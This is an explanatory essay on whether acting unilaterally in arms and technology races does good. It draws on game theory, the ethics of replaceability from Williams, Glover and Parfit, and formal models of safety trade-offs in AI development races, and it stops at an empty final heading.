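# Acting well alone in a technology race: what the historical cases show

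## What is a race, and what would count as acting well in one?

An arms race or technology race is a contest in which states, companies or laboratories each try to get ahead of the others in some weapon or technology. Britain and Germany raced to build warships before the First World War, the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons, and companies and governments now compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). People in such races have often thought them dangerous, and would have slowed down if their rivals had done the same. Without an agreement to slow down together, a party can still act unilaterally, by taking a step that the others have not agreed to follow. For example, a physicist might leave a weapons laboratory, a government might stop testing its weapons, or a company might decline to release a system it has built. Such steps may do some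 good, or they may only let somebody less careful take the lead.

AI companies face this question now. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The heads of several rival American companies soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe the obstacle: each firm may think that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

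### Race dynamics, ordinary competition and arms races

That reasoning is the core of a race dynamic, in which each competitor speeds up or accepts more risk because it expects its rivals to do so. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines the dynamic similarly for AI, as developers or states building and deploying systems quickly to gain a strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe ones.

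Ordinary competition need not work this way. Customers prefer reliable products, and courts can make firms pay for the harm they cause, so a firm with rivals may take more care than a monopolist would. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, lists liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the things that can offset competitive pressure. But these forces may be too weak. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives an early version of this argument. It says competition could lead AI companies to invest less in safety than they themselves would like, which would make careful development a collective action problem that no company can solve by itself.

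Haste alone does not prove a race dynamic either. When the US military developed the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses the case to show how militaries cut corners on new technology, but it also shows that they can do so without a rival. The useful test is whether the actor would have moved as fast, and checked as little, if it had believed that nobody else was close.

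Scholars of war often use "arms race" more narrowly. Scharre used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more nations of comparable strength raise their military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes 20 to 25. Scharre concluded that military AI did not meet this definition. One estimate put US defence spending on AI in fiscal year 2020 at $5 billion, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Scharre still thought the competition was dangerous, because the mere perception of a race could push militaries to field systems before testing them properly.

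The broader definition suits this question better, because the harm comes from how competitors react to each other, and budgets are only one sign of that reaction. It also covers a single competitor who races only because it believes another is racing, whereas Wallace's definition requires at least two nations to be arming rapidly. Such a belief can also start a real race. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at least as able as the best humans in every cognitive field) had yet begun. They pointed to low government investment in the most advanced systems and to staff who still moved freely between laboratories and countries. They feared that a country that set out to win would convince its opponents they had to race too.

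### Two games that look alike

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of a race. In both, two competitors, A and B, each choose to hold back or race. The numbers below, from Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001), show how well A does in each case, and B's results mirror A's.

The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
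| A holds back | 3 | 1 |
| A races | 4 | 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both could have got 3 by holding back.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can run off and catch a hare alone:

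| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 3 |

Here restraint is A's best choice if B also holds back, and its worst if B races. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both sides hold back and one where both race, meaning that neither side can gain by changing course alone. Which one comes about depends on trust. With these payoffs, A can expect to do better by holding back only if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is above three in four. Skyrms notes that a cautious player who thought the odds were even would hunt the hare, which here means racing.

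What acting alone can achieve depends heavily on which table is closer to the truth. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, even a rival who is certain of A's restraint will race, and will do better for it. Only a change in the payoffs, through penalties for example, can alter the result. In a stag hunt, the obstacle is what each side believes about the other, so a visible first step that involves a real sacrifice may be enough to make holding back the rival's best move. A rival who holds back in response is showing reciprocity.

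Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a standard work on conflict between states, applied both games to armaments. States in a stag hunt would like mutual disarmament best, but they may never reach it. If one government suspects that another has misunderstood the situation or cannot control itself, and says so, it gives the other a reason to defect. States also face problems that Rousseau's hunters did not. A government cannot bind its successors, and many of the things it does to make itself safer make its neighbours less safe, which Jervis called the security dilemma. Much also depends on how badly a state would be hurt if a rival cheated, because one that could survive the cheating can wait and see what the rival does. In the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country's margin was large enough to survive a Soviet lead,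 while advocates thought such a lead would almost certainly end in catastrophe.

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that two players face the prisoner's dilemma above repeatedly, with a 60 per cent chance of another round each time, and that each either always races or holds back until the other races and then races for good. Skyrms calculates the expected totals. Two players who start by holding back get 7.5 each. A player who always races against such an opponent gets 7, so exploiting the opponent's restraint is no longer the better choice, and the opponent gets 4. Two who always race get 5 each. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt. Most real races last for years and consist of many moves, which favours restraint. The argument weakens when competitors believe in a finishing line, a point at which the winner dominates for good, because there may then be no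 later round in which to punish or reward anyone.

Writers on the AI race disagree about, among other things, whether it has such a line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the view they oppose, which treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. A side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if it alone abstains. They then lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 to allow for catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead might not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. On those numbers, though, racing still never does worse than abstaining, and it ties only when the other side abstains. The race is a true stag hunt only if racing alone is worse than a mutual halt because it is dangerous even for the winner. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes that further claim about superintelligence, meaning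 AI far beyond human ability, and treats the race as a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt.

The size of the danger can also decide whether there is a dilemma at all. In a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two reckless players get 2 each, while two cautious players get 1 each. Over the whole game, two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each. Two who never do can expect 68, reduced by the chance that the risks they have built up make them lose everything. Once that chance passes about 13 per cent, caution is better for both. Similarly, in formal models of AI races such as Fudenberg and Koh's, only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low and only pacing is stable when it is high, with both possible in between. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues,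 2026) also describes a lopsided case, in which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while the laggard sees a chance and races on.

Competitors may also be wrong about which game they are in. In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, Plous (1993) argued that the superpowers' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War but no longer did. Each side now most wanted mutual reductions and least wanted to disarm alone, but believed that the other most wanted to arm alone. Plous called this a perceptual dilemma and thought that a clear, time-limited series of disarmament steps could resolve it. Some of the evidence was indirect, because it came from Australian and Israeli legislators' estimates of what Soviet and American leaders wanted. But misreading the game is easy. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the Persian-Afghan border. It compared the results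 if Britain built a line, if Russia did and if both did, and favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

### Who can act, and how

Three kinds of actor face these choices, and they control very different things. An individual scientist, engineer or official controls little more than their own work, knowledge and reputation. A company or laboratory decides what it builds and releases, but it has to keep its investors and staff. A government can halt a whole programme and bind everyone within its borders, but it is also responsible for its citizens' safety if its choice proves wrong.

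Actors have five options, though not every actor has all of them. An actor can leave the work, or stay and argue from inside, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. It can withhold knowledge that would help others advance. It can restrain itself first, choosing not to build, test or release something it could. This weakens its position somewhat, but the actor hopes that rivals will follow or that its lead is long enough to absorb the loss. Finally, it can join the race in order to lead it, on the theory that a careful leader is better than a careless one.

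Each move rests on a different guess about other people. Leaving slows a project only if the person is hard to replace. Arguing from inside depends on whether someone with power will listen, and the arguer meanwhile keeps contributing to the project. Withholding a discovery delays others only until another laboratory finds the same thing. Setting an example of restraint works only if a rival can see the restraint and believe it. Joining perhaps rests on the riskiest guess, because the newcomer has to stay more careful than the competitors it displaces, under the same pressures, and do enough good to make up for any speed it adds to the race.

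### Clean hands, good results and sound reasoning

People who disagree about whether someone acted well in a race are often using different standards. One is whether the person avoided doing wrong themselves. By that standard, a chemist who refuses to make poison gas has acted well even if a colleague then makes it. Another is whether the person improved the outcome, in which case the refusal counts only if it made events go better. Judging that requires estimating what would have happened otherwise, including whether someone else would have done the work anyway (the problem of replaceability). The third is whether the person reasoned well from what was known at the time, regardless of the outcome.

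The scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb show how much the verdicts can differ. Most of them acted from fear that Nazi Germany would get one first. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), recounts that Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, after advisers estimated that a bomb would take three to four years. The Americans did not know this, and the article calls them "surely right" to press ahead in 1942 given the intelligence they had. But it judges the results harshly, because there was no German bomb to deter, and the project brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner and gave Soviet spies something to steal. That judgement depends on a guess about what would have happened without the project, which others could dispute. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to build weapons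 of mass killing could judge the project wrong without relying on the intelligence reports or that guess.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse when better information is available. In the late 1950s American experts believed that the Soviet Union led in intercontinental missiles, and they pushed for a rapid build-up. By 1961 US intelligence counted only four such Soviet missiles, while the United States had about forty. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the US Army and Navy had doubted the Soviet lead, but decision-makers sidelined their dissent. Those who had access to these doubts and ignored them reasoned worse than the physicists of 1942, who had little evidence to use.

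### What makes a case worth studying

A historical case must meet three conditions to test whether acting alone does good. First, there must have been a race, or at least a sincere belief in one, because otherwise the actor resisted no pressure to compete. Second, the actor must have had a moral motive, preferably documented in letters, minutes or statements from the time, since people tend to tidy up their reasons in memoirs. Third, the actor must have given up something of value, such as a career, a discovery, a weapon or market share. A government that scraps a missile it already considers useless shows little about restraint. For cases that meet these conditions, we can ask what the actor gave up, what its rivals did next, and what would probably have happened without the act.

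These conditions skew the sample towards people who wanted others to notice what they did, because a scientist who quietly chose another field in 1940 left no record, unlike one who resigned with a public letter.

Pure motives are also rare. A scientist who leaves a weapons project on principle may also be tired of it or worried about family. Governments that give up a class of weapon usually save money by doing so. A company that delays a product for safety's sake may also have found that the product does not work very well yet, or that caution appeals to the customers it wants. Counting only cases where conscience was the sole motive would leave almost nothing to study. A workable requirement is that the moral reason made a difference, so that without it the actor would probably have carried on.

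## Is it wrong to take part if someone else would do the work anyway?

People who build weapons or other dangerous technologies often say that if they refused, someone else would do the work. The physicist Hans Bethe said this about the hydrogen bomb, and founders of AI companies have said much the same about their own systems. If they are right, they would lose their jobs by refusing and change nothing. Philosophers have argued over this defence since the 1970s, often with weapons research as the example.

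### George the chemist

The best-known case comes from Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will otherwise go to a man without scruples, who would probably push the research along faster. The older chemist is making the offer partly because that man's zeal alarms him.

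Williams used the case to criticize utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and would find the answer obvious, since his family gains and the weapons research slows down. Williams traced this answer to "negative responsibility", the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that view, if George refuses, he is responsible for the extra work the keener man does.

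Williams thought the utilitarian answer was wrong because it attacks George's integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and the commitments he has built his life around. Opposition to chemical weapons may be one of those commitments. A utilitarian counts it as one satisfaction among many, and expects George to set it aside because another man's plans make that useful. Williams's objection does not depend on how bad George would feel in the job. He argued that once George treats his revulsion as just an unpleasant feeling to weigh against others, he has already stopped seeing it as a judgement that the work is wrong.

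Williams did not think integrity should always decide the matter. In a companion case, a traveller named Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams supposed that Jim probably should, though he denied this was obvious. He did not settle why the two cases differ, but one possible reason he raised was that Jim's captives are actual people standing in front of him, while the people at risk from George's work are hypothetical or far away. Anyone who thinks distant victims matter just as much will find George's case closer to Jim's than Williams did.

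In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come to rule the world, but not through him. Glover objected that other people may suffer when someone refuses to take part in a wrong. He also denied that overruling a moral feeling destroys a person's integrity. For example, someone who recoils from experiments on animals may consider the experiments' medical value and decide that the first reaction was excessive. Glover still admired people who lived by the principle, but thought that admiring someone's character does not prove that the person chose rightly.

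### Small shares of a large harm

Glover judged acts mainly by their consequences, so he needed another answer to the weapons scientist. He saw that the same excuse would cover hired killers and torturers, because somebody else will always be willing to do their work. He began by separating the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter from the claim that it makes no difference at all.

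Glover answered the first claim with a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's dinner, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, although the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover's principle of divisibility holds that if a hundred such acts add up to a noticeable harm, each one does a hundredth of it. He did not apply it where the result is all or nothing, as in an election, because a surplus vote adds nothing.

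Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, built on this with a case in which a thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. Nobody can feel the effect of any one button, but together they cause severe pain, and Parfit held that each torturer acts as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim by himself. He also held that tiny chances can matter, so a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million risk of killing a million people, especially if many components carry that risk every day. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, accepted Parfit's conclusion about imperceptible harms but disputed his main arguments for it. If the conclusion is right, a scientist on a weapons project with thousands of staff cannot dismiss the work as too small a contribution to matter.

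The possibility of being replaced raises a harder problem than the smallness of one person's contribution. If a spare bandit would take every bean that another left, a bandit who stayed at home would save the villagers nothing. Parfit gave the example of two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither shooter makes things worse, given what the other does, but it seems absurd that neither does wrong. In 1984 Parfit proposed that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Two laboratories that published the same recipe for a nerve gas on the same day would be in the same position as the two shooters.

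Other philosophers doubted that belonging to a group could matter so much. Eggleston (2009), in *Does Participation Matter*, found Parfit inconsistent on whether it matters to take part in something without affecting it. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, used Parfit's case of thousands of people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart for thirsty men in the desert. She argued that if one more pint does nothing for the men, it is unclear how adding it counts as doing one's part. If the point is only to express concern, holding up a banner would do as well. By the same reasoning, a scientist who refuses weapons work only to express disapproval could write a letter instead. Nefsky concluded that a good account must show how the individual act can help bring about the result.

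Parfit had by then changed his mind. In his unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that we never need to appeal to the effects of what a group does together. Instead, he argued, we should ask what each person had reason to believe his own act would do. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had every reason to think he was killing someone, and so each acted wrongly. By this reasoning, George would need to consider the evidence that a replacement exists and what that replacement would do.

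### How much does a refusal remove?

Suppose that an employer has a 0.9 chance of filling a post if one candidate refuses it, and that the replacement would contribute 95 per cent as much. Without the first candidate, the expected contribution is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 of what it would have been. The refusal therefore removes 1 − 0.855 = 0.145, or 14.5 per cent. Ten points of that come from the chance that the post stays empty, and 4.5 from the weaker replacement. Other assumptions give very different answers:

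| Chance that someone else fills the post | Replacement's contribution | Effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | no change |
| 0.9 | 95% | removes 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 80% | removes 60% |
| 0.9 | 120% | adds 8% |

The excuse is literally true only in the first row. The last row resembles George's case, in which refusing speeds up the research. With a 0.9 chance of a replacement, refusing has this effect only if the replacement would contribute at least 11 per cent more than the person who refused.

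People who use the excuse tend to assume the first row without checking. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours once promoted the idea of replaceability, sometimes as a partial defence of harmful jobs, and later apologised for making it look too simple. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that employers often struggle to hire, and that the person who gets an offer is the top candidate and may be much better than the next. It adds that even half of a great harm is a great harm.

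The calculation also covers only one post. A full comparison would weigh the whole world if a person takes the job against the whole world if they don't, which *There are at least four ways of thinking about replaceability* calls the God view. If the replacement leaves another weapons laboratory to take the job, that laboratory loses a worker, but if he leaves cancer research, the refusal does harm that the table omits.

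Glover thought that such side effects were the best reply to the weapons scientist. Someone who refuses can look for more useful research, and can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. A refusal on principle may also make colleagues think less of the work. A scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive people every day, and may find it hard to stop doing so outside the laboratory. Williams expected George's example to have little effect, because George was not prominent and other chemists had probably made up their minds. Glover also admitted that for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, taking the job could be better on balance.

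### Counting the good in the same way

If someone else would do the work anyway, taking part makes less difference to the good that results as well as the harm. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) gives the example of a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. Her replacement would have saved nine, so she makes a difference of one. 80,000 Hours described it as a mistake to ignore either the harm of a bad job or the good of a useful one because someone else would do it. Someone who joins a dangerous project to improve it can easily dismiss the harm this way while forgetting that a replacement might also have done some of the good.

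Suppose a job does 100 units of harm and 30 units of good, such as safety improvements. A candidate who uses the earlier figures to discount only the harm compares 14.5 units of harm with 30 of good, and accepts. But if the replacement would also do 95 per cent of the good, the candidate adds only 4.35 units of good against 14.5 of harm. Discounting both at the same rate reduces the amounts but can't change which is larger.

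The discounts for harm and good may differ, which can change the answer. If the replacement would do 95 per cent of the harm but only half of the good, the candidate adds 14.5 units of harm and 16.5 of good, a small net benefit. The case for joining therefore depends entirely on how differently the candidate would behave than the replacement, which is easy to overestimate before starting work.

MacAskill used such a difference to defend some controversial careers. An engineer at a petrochemical company might cause no more emissions than her replacement would, and give away much of a salary that the replacement would have kept. MacAskill did not extend this defence to hired killers or camp guards, and he granted, at least for argument's sake, that George had a strong reason to refuse. His historical example was Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the money to save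 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories badly. The defence works for Schindler because almost nobody else in his place would have done the same, so it would not cover an owner who ran the same factories at full speed.

### When everyone expects the others to go ahead

So far we have treated the replacement's behaviour as fixed, but the replacement may accept because of the same reasoning. Suppose ten chemists are qualified for George's post, and all of them would rather nobody did the work. Each expects that one of the others would accept, so each decides to say yes if asked. The first to get the offer takes it, and she is right that refusing would have achieved nothing, because the second chemist would have accepted for the same reason. But her belief that someone else would accept is true only because they all believe it. If each had expected the others to refuse, each would have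 had a reason to refuse too, and the post would have stayed empty.

Laboratories and governments in a race can trap themselves when each treats the others' progress as proof that it was right to go ahead. Parfit's 1988 draft contains a simple version of this trap, which he took from the philosopher Donald Regan. Two people get the best result if both choose B, the second-best if both choose A, and a bad one if they choose differently. If a joker convinces each that the other will choose A, both should choose A, and they miss the best result even though neither reasoned badly. A mistaken intelligence report about a rival's weapons could have the same effect.

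Glover rejected the obvious reply, which is to ask what would happen if everyone took the job. Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that a full description of the act has to include the replacement. The question is then what would happen if everyone took such jobs when an equally able person would otherwise do so, and the answer is again that nothing would change. Ignoring how others will react can be disastrous. For example, a state in a nuclear standoff might disarm because the world would be better if every state did, and then find that no other state had disarmed.

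The strength of the reason to refuse depends on how much one loses by refusing alone. Parfit noted that if a lone refusal makes nothing worse, even the slightest chance that enough others will refuse is a reason to refuse. In a stag hunt, where holding back alone leaves one worse off, the chance has to be much higher, above three in four with the payoffs used earlier.

Those chances can change as people watch each other. If each of the other nine chemists has an even chance of refusing, independently of the rest, the probability that at least one would accept is 99.8 per cent. If each has a nine-in-ten chance of refusing, it falls to 61 per cent. Early refusals therefore seem to achieve almost nothing directly, but each may make later ones more likely and more effective. Glover called such self-reinforcing changes spirals, and warned that nobody can say in advance where one will start. A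 refusal has to be visible to set one off. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less", but a scientist who turns down a job quietly does little to create that climate.

### What the argument excuses

At best, the argument from replaceability shows that someone has not made things worse by taking part. It shows this for a junior chemist who has good evidence that an equally able person would otherwise take the post for reasons of his own, and who then does no more damage than that person would have done. The argument does not by itself give the chemist a reason to take the job. George had other reasons to consider, because he had a family to support and could keep out a more dangerous man.

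The argument that someone else would do the work anyway also fails to address objections to the act itself. As 80,000 Hours points out, if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first. Sharing responsibility doesn't reduce each person's blame either. Parfit thought that his two gunmen each deserved more than half the blame of a single murderer.

The excuse that someone else would do the work is weakest for the people who matter most to a race. Competitors pay exceptional scientists heavily because they cannot easily find others as good, so these scientists have the least reason to call themselves replaceable. The excuse is also weak for those who start a race. Parfit imagined that his gunmen had agreed beforehand that both would shoot. When they fired, either could say that the victim would have died anyway, but neither could have said so when they made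 the agreement, because neither would have gone ahead without the other. Likewise, a government whose weapons programme prompts a rival to begin one cannot later use the rival's programme to excuse its original decision.

Competitors who carry on also remain responsible for their own choices. Williams remarked that if Jim refused to shoot and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. If a scientist quits and the laboratory director hires a more ruthless replacement, the director makes the same false claim by blaming the scientist who quit for the harm the replacement does.

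## How much can one careful competitor change?

A competitor that takes more care than its rivals usually gives up some speed. If it gives up too much, a less careful rival finishes first and the extra care protects nobody. Economists and political scientists have developed formal models to work out how much care a competitor can take without losing the race, and several build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

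### What a lead can buy

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster for everyone.

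A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options. It can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can overtake, but to make up the gap it must cut its own safety to just below s − D, so winning is worth about s − D. The follower will let the leader win only if

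s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader can therefore sustain a safety level of at most D/e, or full safety if D/e is 1 or more. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the highest safety the leader can choose and still be sure of winning the race is 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5, the follower could win with safety just under 0.3, and would prefer a nearly 30 per cent chance of success to losing, which it values at zero. Halving the enmity to 0.5 raises the leader's limit to 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster to 60 per cent, the same improvement as doubling the lead.

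Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same level of enmity, but only the follower's enters this calculation. Without risking defeat, a well-meaning leader can be no more careful than a selfish one with the same lead, unless it can make its rival mind losing less.

### A competitor that does not mind losing

Suppose one of the two teams has e = 0, meaning it wants the winner to be safe but does not care who wins. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out this case, but we can work it out from the paper's rules.

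If the careful team is behind by D, it can overtake the leader only by taking at least D less care, which it never wants to do. A leader who knows this can choose full safety and still win. In a two-team race, a careful follower known not to mind losing can therefore remove the danger completely. Other followers limit this effect. If the careful team is 0.2 behind and a third team with enmity of 1 is 0.3 behind, the leader's safety rises only from 0.2 to 0.3, because the leader must still stay ahead of the third team.

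A careful team that is ahead has a harder problem. At equal speed it is safer than its rival by D, so it has a good reason to want to win, and therefore to race. Suppose its lead is 0.2 and its rival's enmity is 1. If the leader starts at full safety, the rival can pass it by setting its own safety just under 0.8. The leader can retake the lead by reducing its safety to slightly below 1, and the world would still be safer than if the rival won. The rival then cuts its safety again. Each cut makes sense given the one before, and the cuts stop only when the leader's safety is down to 0.2 and the rival's is 0.

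The leader would do better to commit itself to full safety and let the rival pass. The rival would then have no reason to go much below 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be about 20 per cent instead of 80. But this works only if the rival believes the commitment and has no other competitor to fear. If another team were 0.05 behind the rival, those two would race each other down to a safety of 0.05, and the leader would have done better to stay in front at 0.2. Staying ahead is also safer when the lead is long. With a lead of 0.6, the leader can stay ahead at a safety of 0.6, while stepping aside yields about 0.4. Anthropic has made one of its safety commitments specifically for the case where it leads.

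Careful states face the same pressure in a later model, from *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). The model assumes that some states, probably democracies, would mind a disaster more than others. Such a state chooses less safety when its rival is careless than when its rival is equally careful.

### Does it help to know how rivals are doing?

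Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which teams know different amounts. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with skipping precautions. With µ = 2 and enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
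| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the danger here because it shows teams when cutting corners would benefit them. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but if all teams know each other's capabilities, even a strong leader takes risks when a rival is close behind. Full knowledge may be safer than private knowledge, however, when enmity is low and skill matters little.

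Adding teams usually increases the danger, because it makes it more likely that some team is close to the leader. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

These results assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so that a team with a lower score sometimes wins. The more luck there is, the less a team gains by cutting safety. Formulas from Roussel and colleagues can be applied to two evenly matched countries, one of which races at a safety level of 0.85 while the other pauses. If the uncertainty about who will win is low (0.1 on the model's scale), racing raises the racing country's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. If the uncertainty is ten times higher, racing raises it only to 54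 per cent.

Whether openness makes a race safer also depends on how much luck affects the outcome. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only when small advantages nearly always decide the race. Otherwise, the race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. They suggest that small advantages are often less decisive early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and become more decisive as the goal gets closer.

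The historical examples fit the model loosely. In 1957 the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and President Eisenhower, who had not been hurrying the American programme, made it a priority. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no race followed. But South Africa had no close competitor in building them, so building them openly might not have started a race either.

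Fudenberg and Koh give a stronger reason for openness. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team settles on one safety level, so knowledge only helps it undercut the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other over time and can speed up or pause at any moment. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating on a mutual pause more tempting. A careful company that publishes its progress may alarm a close rival, but it also makes a shared slowdown easier to maintain.

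### The competitor who is behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), found that a longer lead is not always safer, contrary to what the D/e formula suggests. In the paper's model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer one, or wait and learn more. A state that learns enough can deploy the technology without risk.

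A follower gives up if it has no real chance of winning or would not much mind losing. A follower is dangerous if it hates to lose and has a fair chance of winning with what it already has. It gambles, and the leader may then take more risk too, to finish before the follower causes a disaster. If this follower catches up, the race can become safer, because the follower can compete with a version of the technology it understands better. A careful leader may therefore increase the danger by moving moderately far ahead of such a rival, though a large enough lead may end the contest.

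People behaved similarly in a laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who were losing chose the unsafe option more often. They also responded to their opponent's last move, which gives a careful player some influence. This is limited evidence about real races, because the participants were playing a game and had no company or country to protect.

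In the same model by Stafford and colleagues, sharing safety research can increase the danger. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the follower holds off, and above 20 per cent the leader does too. An improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could raise the overall danger, because both states would stop waiting. Further improvements would bring the danger down again. Reducing enmity never raised the risk in their model.

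### How much time does slowing down alone buy?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how long three AI companies would take to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, and how likely a catastrophe would be. If the companies race, they take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the same pace for all three, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

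A company that adopts the slower pace alone gets only part of this benefit, because its rivals slow down only partly. Each rival still gains by arriving first and bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions from a scenario, so the exact figures mean little. There is a clearer basis for expecting a common rule to achieve more than one company's restraint, because those two incentives remain when only one company slows down.

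Small amounts of restraint may delay companies less than they fear. In Gan's model, a company that cuts the share of its computing power devoted to research from 50 to 25 per cent arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because the company's stock of chips keeps growing, so it also gains only about four months for safety work.

A leader gives up more by pausing completely. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. That figure comes from the model's assumed 12-month catch-up time, so it should not count as a finding. The real number depends on how far ahead the leader is and how quickly the follower can copy it.

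A leader that pauses should expect its rival to close the gap. In Fudenberg and Koh's careful equilibrium, the leader goes a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either that research or its rival catches up. The follower races the whole time, and both pause once they are level, provided they are not too far beyond what is safe. A rival that speeds up while the leader waits may therefore still be willing to cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh also show that a firm can gain by pausing alone, since its rival also wants to avoid a disaster and may stop racing if the risk is high.

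### Would a government believe a promise of restraint?

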